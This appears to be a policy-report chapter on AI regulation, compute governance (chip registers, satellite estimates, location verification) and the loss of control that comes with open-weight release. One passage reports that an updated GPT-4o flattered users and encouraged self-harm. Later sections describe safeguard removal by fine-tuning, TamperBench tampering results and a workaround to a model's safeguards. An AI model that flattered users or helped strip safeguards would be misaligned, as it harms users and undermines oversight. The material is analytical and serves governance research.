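SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the transparency law. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation.

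If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This demanding standard matters because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

The new whistleblower rules do not protect an engineer who finds a problem but has no responsibility for safety, although California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of violations. They also do not protect disclosures to journalists. A careful understatement of risk may also be legal. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company could defend a claim of "less than 2" when its own estimate was just below 2.

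New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection and drops the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. General employment law may still help some workers. But without audits or specific protection for staff, the regulator will have few independent ways to check whether a filing is true.

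### Compliance so far

There is little public evidence on whether companies obey these laws. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a confidential channel that California has opened for incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks. The state's first summary of incidents, due in 2027, will combine and anonymise them. If it lists very few, readers will struggle to tell whether little went wrong, the definition was too narrow, or companies failed to report. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, and the state's first summary is due in 2028.

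There is more evidence from the EU, although it mostly concerns promises and inquiries. The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it. Signing shows willingness but does not prove compliance. In early December, the Commission was still gathering facts about OpenAI and Anthropic. The lack of a fine after four months of enforcement powers is weak evidence either way, since a careful investigation takes longer.

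The European Commission has sources of information besides developers' own accounts. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission that its developer has broken the rules, and they may notice missing documents or poor security before a regulator does. The EU AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so researchers and competitors can point out any they know of that are missing. They can't do this for a model that its developer has never announced, because only the developer and whoever supplied the chips would have records of its training.

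## Tracking chips, data centres and what they compute

A developer that never announces a model still has to buy or rent chips and house, power and cool them. Each step leaves evidence outside the company, so a government that tracks hardware can check some of what developers report and may notice unreported projects.

### Computing power, data and algorithms

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Sastry and colleagues argued that four properties of computing power make it much easier for governments to control than data or algorithms.

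Computing power is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Data and algorithms are harder to detect. At roughly four bytes per token, the training text for Llama 3.1 would have filled about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, and a short paper can describe an algorithm.

Computing hardware is excludable, meaning that its owner or a government can keep others from using it. A chip can be in only one company's rack at a time, and customs officers can stop a shipment of chips. By contrast, someone can copy a dataset without removing the original, and nobody can take back a training method that rivals have read.

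Computing power can also be quantified. Two parties can agree on a total calculated from the number of chips, their speed and their hours of use. Data and algorithms have no comparable measure. A terabyte of textbooks is more useful than a terabyte of spam, and researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve.

Finally, the chip supply chain is concentrated, whereas anyone can collect web pages or invent an algorithm. A few firms design the leading chips, a few factories make them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

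The chip supply chain may not stay concentrated, because a government that uses this concentration to cut off another country gives that country a reason to make its own chips. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of their approach. So far the supply chain has mostly stayed concentrated. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. But a register run by the United States and its allies would probably not include Huawei's chips.

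The 2024 paper is more a list of options than a programme. Its authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which mechanisms would be desirable.

### Registers of chips and clusters

A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. The manufacturer would enter the serial number when the chip left the factory, and every later seller would have to name the buyer. Barnett considers newly made chips much easier to track than those already sold, so a register that started today would miss many older chips until they wore out.

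Inspectors could check the register without seeing every chip. Suppose a cloud company has registered 10,000 chips and secretly moved 100 of them abroad. If an inspector picks n serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the probability of finding at least one missing is about:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With n = 300, the probability is about 95 per cent. This figure holds only if the inspector chooses the chips and the owner has no time to rearrange them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises a bill before the US Congress for mentioning "periodic" audits but not random or short-notice ones, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors work on the same principle.

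A register of chips would show how much computing power each owner has, but not who rents it or what they use it for. Whoever keeps the register would also need to protect it well, because rivals could learn a good deal about a company's plans from a full list of its chips. A register that covered only clusters of 1,000 chips or more would exempt universities and small firms, but it would miss anyone running a downloaded model on 16 chips. Covering every cluster that can run a capable model would mean registering a large part of the ordinary computing industry.

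No international register was close to operating in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. In the United States, the requirement to report very large clusters ended when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

### Estimating a data centre from outside

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre even if its owner has registered nothing. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to estimate the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page in the group's directory of data centres, adds dates and assumptions. The estimate took six steps:

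1. The researchers chose the buildings that could hold AI chips. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to pack in more than ten times as much power as the industry average, so the researchers excluded the northern zone, which left four finished buildings.
2. They identified the type, size and number of the cooling units on those buildings. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power the equipment inside can draw. The total came to 286 megawatts.
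3. They allowed for empty racks. Racks in the area are reportedly about 76 per cent full, which reduces the figure to about 217 megawatts.
4. They looked for signs of activity. Moving fan blades leave coloured ghosts in a satellite image, working cooling towers give off vapour, and staff park their cars outside. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, with about 170 megawatts between them.
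5. They used Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to work out which chips the buildings held. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
6. They converted the total into H100-equivalents. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100 (the match with the occupancy rate is a coincidence), so the 910Cs count as about 80,000 H100s. The older chips bring the total to about 81,000.

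The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. Suppose an overseer wants to know if the site could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. At the speed that Meta got from its H100s:

10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 36 days

The low estimate gives 80 days and the high estimate gives 21, so the answer is yes in both cases, provided Huawei's chips work together about as efficiently as Meta's did. But if two countries had agreed to declare all their chips, this method could not confirm Huawei's declaration, because the interval is 105,000 H100-equivalents wide, enough to hide more than six clusters the size of Meta's.

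The images also made the project visible long before it was running. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch AI followed the construction with seven high-resolution images. Anyone can legally buy such images, so this method is the cheapest and needs no new law.

Estimating a whole country's capacity is harder. Horinger had used about 11 per cent of the 910C chips sold, and Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. If each of those held as many 910Cs as Horinger, the three sites would account for only about a third of those sold. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own estimate of more than 24 gigawatts is based on mapping over 1,000 facilities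 one by one and includes data centres of all kinds.

Governments with access to electricity records can use them to narrow such estimates. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable now for rough detection, although it can't by itself identify AI training and no published study gives its rate of false alarms. It also misses smaller projects. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would be normal for a supermarket. Spreading training over many sites weakens any method that detects a project by its size.

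### Know-your-customer checks

Neither a register nor a satellite shows who is renting the chips in a data centre. Know-your-customer checks, like those banks run on new account holders, would require cloud companies to establish who their large customers are, who ultimately owns them, and what they want the computing power for.

The company would not have to read its customers' data or code. Under a scheme by Egan and Heim that Ansari describes, it would count the chip-hours each customer used and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. At the speed of Meta's chips, 10²⁶ FLOP takes:

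10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A warning set at a tenth of that would apply only to customers who used at least about 7 million chip-hours. Almost no customer comes near that amount, which addresses much of the worry about surveillance. However, the check would miss small-scale misuse, such as fine-tuning a small model on fraudulent emails.

Cloud companies already collect most of the necessary information in order to bill customers, and Ansari considers these records usable for monitoring today. Ansari rates the checks themselves lower, as "near-term", because a customer could divide its work among several providers or move to a country without such a rule. To notice this, providers would have to share information about customers with each other or with the government. Sharing only the totals of customers above the warning level would expose less than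 sharing customer lists. None of these measures would cover a company that owned its chips.

For the United States, the most urgent use of these checks is to find out how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad and what they use it for. Controls on shipping chips don't necessarily stop a company from using them over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote use of foreign chips at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without know-your-customer checks or something similar.

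Biden's order, now revoked, required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Commerce Department has since issued rules on remote access that affect countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia plans to apply these rules worldwide, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

### Smuggling

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count because the people who move them avoid leaving records. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That median is more than eight times the size of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, though the low figure is smaller than that cluster. The chips would not need to be in one place to run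 models. At 16 chips per copy, 140,000 H100s could run 8,750 copies of Llama 3.1.

Nvidia long maintained that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was taking place. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. His admission makes it hard to dispute that smuggling happens, but it doesn't narrow the range of estimates of how much occurs.

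Huang testified that he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

Huang told senators that Nvidia can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. A manufacturer can refuse new orders, but it has no general right to inspect or recall chips it has already sold. The random checks described above would need a law or a sales contract that gave someone the right to inspect the chips.

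### Location verification

Location verification would let a chip provide evidence of where it is. One method relies on the speed of light. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a chip a question and receives an answer t milliseconds later, the signal has travelled there and back, so:

distance ≤ 100 km × t

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since busy networks add delays. The chip has to sign its answers with a secret key so that no other machine can reply in its place, which works only as long as the key stays secret.

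Location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by the research centre CSET in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not to distinguish neighbouring warehouses. A chip's location also doesn't show what it is computing or for whom.

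In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking rules in one bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

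Nvidia's actions soon gave Foster some support. On 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, and it already covers more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about as many as Horinger holds. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had given no start date.

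Software that a customer installs mainly tracks honest customers, since a smuggler wouldn't install it. Nvidia can still question the buyer of any chip that stops reporting or never starts. Barnett wants the next generation of chips to have a stronger version, a tamper-resistant mechanism that is always on and disables the chip if its location can't be verified. This would catch far more smuggling, but it would also let whoever controlled the mechanism shut down other countries' computers, including those of hospitals and newspapers. Chips that only report their location carry much less of this risk, so they are a good place to start.

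Congress may soon require some form of tracking. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on the day of Huang's testimony. None of the bills had become law by 4 December.

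The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. In the March 2026 version that Rehman quotes, the department could choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, and would have up to a year to impose one. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and also targets remote access to chips in overseas data centres. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, which would help keep the supply chain concentrated.

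China has objected that such measures threaten global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026). Governments outside the dispute may also hesitate to buy chips that send information to an American company or agency.

### Checking what chips are doing

Even with an accurate chip register and verified locations, an inspector visiting a data centre could not see whether the chips are training a new model. The inspector would need evidence about the computation, but the company has good reasons to keep its code, data and weights private. Researchers have proposed several ways to get this evidence without exposing the private information.

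The least intrusive is to ask for a declaration and check that the totals add up. Suppose a company has 16,384 H100s and declares everything they did over 90 days. At Meta's speed, the chips could have performed:

16,384 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the company declares one training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it has to explain the other quarter of the capacity. It might say that the chips were processing customers' requests or waiting for repairs. Idle chips draw less power, so electricity meter readings provide a check on the claim about repairs.

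Measurements of power and network traffic can also help to distinguish training from inference. In large-scale training, copies of the model work on different examples and must keep exchanging their adjustments to the weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one set of adjustments is about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a thousand-token answer to a user is a few kilobytes. An inspector could measure the volume of traffic between groups of chips without reading its contents. The difference is smaller for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating text, as it does in ordinary use.

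Ansari reports that software trained on such signals has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten kinds of model. But many of its alarms could be false if only a small share of jobs are AI training. If 50 of 1,000 large computing jobs were AI training, and the software classified 95 per cent of both training and other jobs correctly, it would flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs, so half of its alarms would be false. This would be tolerable if an alarm led to a phone call, but not if it switched off the customer's chips. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to disguise their work.

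A stronger check would have the company commit to its records in advance. During training, it would save copies of the model at intervals and give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector would later choose one interval at random, and a secure computer that both sides trusted would repeat that part of the training. If the result matched the next fingerprint, the company could not have made up that part of the record. The inspector would learn only whether it matched. This kind of proof of training is among the least mature mechanisms Ansari reviews.

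The chips themselves could also keep count. Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters that H100s already contain, but engineers built those for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them through the chip's control software. Another would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it would oversee everything that entered or left the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The third would scatter up to 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the blocks would use at most:

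(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 0.5 per cent

On-chip metering would therefore need little extra silicon. The larger obstacle is time, because no working prototype exists. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms in all. The ratings for monitoring show how far apart the proposals are:

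| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | Cover one provider's customers and no privately owned chips |
| Recognising training from power and network signals | Usable now with a cooperative operator; near-term against evasion | Nobody has systematically tested it against disguise |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | No published error rates |
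| Know-your-customer checks | Near-term | Customers can divide work among providers |
| On-chip metering | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

All of these methods are more useful for training than for inference, where most misuse would happen. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews another 20 mechanisms for overseeing models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that major companies already run commercially. But that readiness depends on the company being honest and the user having low or medium skill. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state running the model. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, although controls on the platform that serves it can survive.

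The study rates only models that commercial providers serve, and many of the mechanisms become ineffective when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine. Extending them there would mean monitoring home computers and small offices. Even at a large provider, monitoring inference can involve individual people's questions, whereas monitoring training involves a company's use of its chips. The privacy objection is therefore much stronger for inference, and it supports Sastry and colleagues' advice to use these controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs.

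### Verification between states

A government can order a company in its own country to let inspectors in, but it has no such power over a rival government, which may help its companies to cheat. Any agreement between states to limit AI development would therefore need checks that work against a well-funded opponent.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification for facilities with thousands of advanced chips. One consists of security features built into the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the rest. If each had only an even chance of catching a violation, and the layers were fully independent, the chance that all six would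 miss it would be:

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent

A government that controls both the data centre and its staff might defeat several layers of monitoring at once. Many of the devices have not yet been built or tested under attack.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), is more hopeful. It concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Ansari found, however, that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature. Both conclusions can be true because different agreements require different kinds of evidence. Satellites and visits could do much to verify a promise not to build data centres above a certain size, but verifying a promise not to train certain models in permitted data centres would require evidence about the computation.

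Ansari also argues that inspectors only need hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This is more realistic than requiring tamper-proof hardware, but it helps only if the other states respond when they find signs of tampering.

Few governments would let a rival inspect their military data centres, a political problem that better hardware won't solve. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. If states did not trust the monitoring of their chips, a last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. This would be easy to check but extremely expensive, because the chips could do no useful work while they were off.

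Finished models would be harder to deal with than chips. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and a state could not prove that it had deleted them all. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett uses these difficulties to argue that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. The restraint in question is a ban on training above a set amount of compute, with large clusters of chips gathered in monitored data centres and each state able to check the others. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies 15 ways in which this could become impractical and judges how hard it would be to recover from each:

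| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Operators learn to defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips | Algorithms keep improving |
| AI companies gain political influence | Governments can't track new chip production | New methods need far less compute, or gain ability through inference |
| States refuse verification | Training across many sites becomes practical | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model |
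| States can't deter or punish violations | Restrictions on research fail | Someone releases such a model |
| | Society comes to depend on AI | Someone releases a model that can survive without human help |
| | Geopolitics changes, for example through war | |

Some of these losses would make others worse. For example, if governments lose track of existing chips, better algorithms become more dangerous because there is more unmonitored hardware to use them on. Barnett wants governments to take several first steps early, none of which would stop anyone from developing AI today: tracking chips, keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, developing monitoring mechanisms, requiring companies to report capabilities, and starting talks between the United States and China.

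The table is one researcher's judgement, and some entries are disputable. For instance, political influence may be harder to reverse than the table indicates once a company is important to a country's economy. But the general argument is reasonable. A government should take a cheap precaution against a permanent loss even if it thinks the loss unlikely.

The argument is strongest for research on monitoring, because the technology would take years to reach wide use. If chip firms began work on metering in January 2027, the new chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. A government that waited for proof of danger would get the technology too late. The argument is nearly as strong for tracking chips as they are sold, since finding them later would cost far more.

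The case is much weaker for limiting how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and offering them cloud access instead. This would keep chips where governments can watch them, but it would also make universities and small companies depend on a few cloud providers, which could raise prices or refuse them service. Barnett's table lists only the powers that governments might lose. People can also lose freedoms that are hard to recover, and a state that has built a system for watching and licensing computers may not want to dismantle it. Sastry and colleagues propose some protections against this, including legal safeguards and regular reviews of which technologies the controls cover.

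Better algorithms are a problem for the whole approach, because tracking chips does nothing to stop them. Take an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today, and use the slowest rate in Barnett's range, a threefold fall in the compute needed each year. By mid-2032, after five and a half years, the requirement would be:

10²⁶ ÷ 3^5.5 ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

About 70 H100s could perform that much computation in 100 days. On-chip metering might be ready just in time to monitor the frontier models of 2032, but to control the capabilities of today's frontier models, it would have to cover clusters that a small company could own. Small developers may gain less than average from better algorithms, but at any of the faster rates of algorithmic progress, the computation required would fall further.

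Acting early on hardware would therefore give governments time to watch new abilities appear at a small number of large sites. It would not keep those abilities rare, and it would have little effect on models whose weights are already public.

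## What a developer gives up by publishing model weights

Publishing a model's weights puts the model largely beyond the reach of chip tracking and ends most of the developer's control over it. How much control the developer loses depends on who could use the model before, which the words "open" and "closed" describe poorly. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for finer distinctions.

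### Degrees of access

| Degree of access | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The developer |
| Selected partners | Organisations that the developer has approved | The developer |
| Public service | Anyone who accepts the terms | The developer and its cloud companies |
| Public service with fine-tuning | The same people, who can also adapt a version for themselves | The developer and its cloud companies |
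| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone |
| Weights with training data and code | The same people, who can also study the training and try to repeat it | Anyone |

A company can make closely related models available to different degrees. In September 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A model's availability can also change. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, as the law firm Steptoe reported.

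The largest step in the table is from offering a model as a service to letting people download its weights. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a service changes how one version of it behaves, but the developer can inspect the customer's training data and delete the fine-tuned version. These controls sometimes fail. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's safeguards through its fine-tuning service. It adds that removing safeguards from public weights is far cheaper and irreversible.

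Many people call any downloadable model "open source". In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall calls this imprecise shorthand, because developers don't usually release the training data or code. Open-source software comes with its source code, so a programmer can see how it was made and rebuild it. Someone with only a model's weights can run and alter the model but can't repeat its training.

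Licences can add restrictions too. The Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone use, modify and distribute its Kimi K3 model. But TechInformed reports that some businesses selling access to the model must make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that products above a certain number of users or amount of revenue must carry its branding. Kimi K3 is therefore open-weight but not open-source in the usual sense. This distinction matters to researchers and competitors, but much less for misuse, because a criminal needs only the weights.

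### Five powers over a closed model

Every request to a closed model goes through computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can therefore see how people use the model, filter what goes in and out, ban users, repair the safeguards, and withdraw the model.

A developer that couldn't see how people use its model would rarely know whom to ban or what to fix. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to study attempts to get past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy has real downsides with customers, some of whom presumably don't want an AI company to keep their work for a month.

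A filter is usually a separate program, often a small AI model called a classifier, that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. If someone finds a way around it, the developer can train a better one and install it for all users at once.

If a repair is not enough, a developer that has kept the weights private can withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

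After publishing a model's weights, a developer still has some control over the model, but less than before. It can supply a filter with the weights, but users can leave it off. It can publish a corrected model, but anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it. Taking the file down makes the model harder to find but does not affect existing copies. The AI Security Institute concluded in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that developers permanently lose the means to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw a model. The institute also recognises the benefits of openness, including that no provider can change or discontinue a model its users depend on.

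Hosting companies retain some of the powers that the developer gives up. Many people use open-weight models through these companies, which can monitor and filter their customers' use and ban customers. This probably covers a lot of ordinary use. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese open-weight models in August 2026. But a user banned by one host can try another or rent chips to run the model.

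The developer of a closed model also has to use its powers well. The research group FAR.AI tested how much it would cost an attacker to make four closed models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. A badly protected closed model may be no safer on a given day than an open one, but xAI and Google can still repair their models' safeguards.

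Publishing one model's weights can weaken the safeguards of other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models. Those flaws would be harder to find through a service whose provider monitors its use.

### Why trained refusals are not enough

Published models keep one safeguard, their training to refuse dangerous requests. That training changes the weights, so every downloaded copy refuses the same requests at first.

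A person who can download the weights can change them. Refusal training mainly makes a model withhold answers it could still give, so someone who undoes that training gets a model that retains nearly all of its knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the work harder.

Removing a model's safeguards is not very hard at present. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an early experiment that removed the refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested models that people had altered in this way. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), published in The Irish Times, reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten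 minutes with free software and no specialist hardware. Altered models answered requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The download figure comes from him, and it does not show how many people used the models or for what. Many may have wanted only fiction that the original would not write. The newspaper also did not report whether the dangerous answers were correct or would have helped anyone. Its test is good evidence of how easily an amateur can remove refusals, but much weaker evidence of how much harm follows.

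In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness more systematically. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had specially strengthened, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the models complied. To make sure the altered models were still useful, they counted only versions that lost no more than 10 per cent of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

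For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74. The strengthened models also failed. Hossain and colleagues report that designers of such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, whereas independent testers have found that the best defences last for several hundred. Their own figures assume a patient attacker who keeps the best of many attempts, but an attacker has to succeed only once and can then share the altered model. The main comparison covered only small models (up to 8 billion parameters), although the researchers tested some larger ones separately.

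Google told the Financial Times that the removal of safeguards was a known challenge for all open models, and that it tested its own models rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said the company does not release models it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Both replies focus on what happens before publication, which is reasonable because a developer can do little afterwards.

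### Switching off Fable and Mythos

A developer that keeps its model's weights to itself can still shut the model off, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before it gave any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, as well as those abroad. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

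The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a workaround. Steptoe's account adds that, in one case, the model also showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow finding should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

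On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's account in The Free Press Journal.

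Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set conditions for lifting the restrictions on Anthropic's models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to do so.

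The government may not have had the legal authority for its order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule the Commerce Department cited concerns military-intelligence uses in specified countries, yet the order covered all foreign nationals. The department would also have to show that someone who receives an answer to a prompt has received the technology itself. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and a Fable user never sees the weights. Officials could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. According to the essay, this argument is doubtful because giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the same rules, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

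Handing over the weights themselves would probably count as releasing the technology. But the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and that exemption seems to fit a published model much better than a closed one. Publishing a model could therefore put it beyond this legal power as well as the developer's control.

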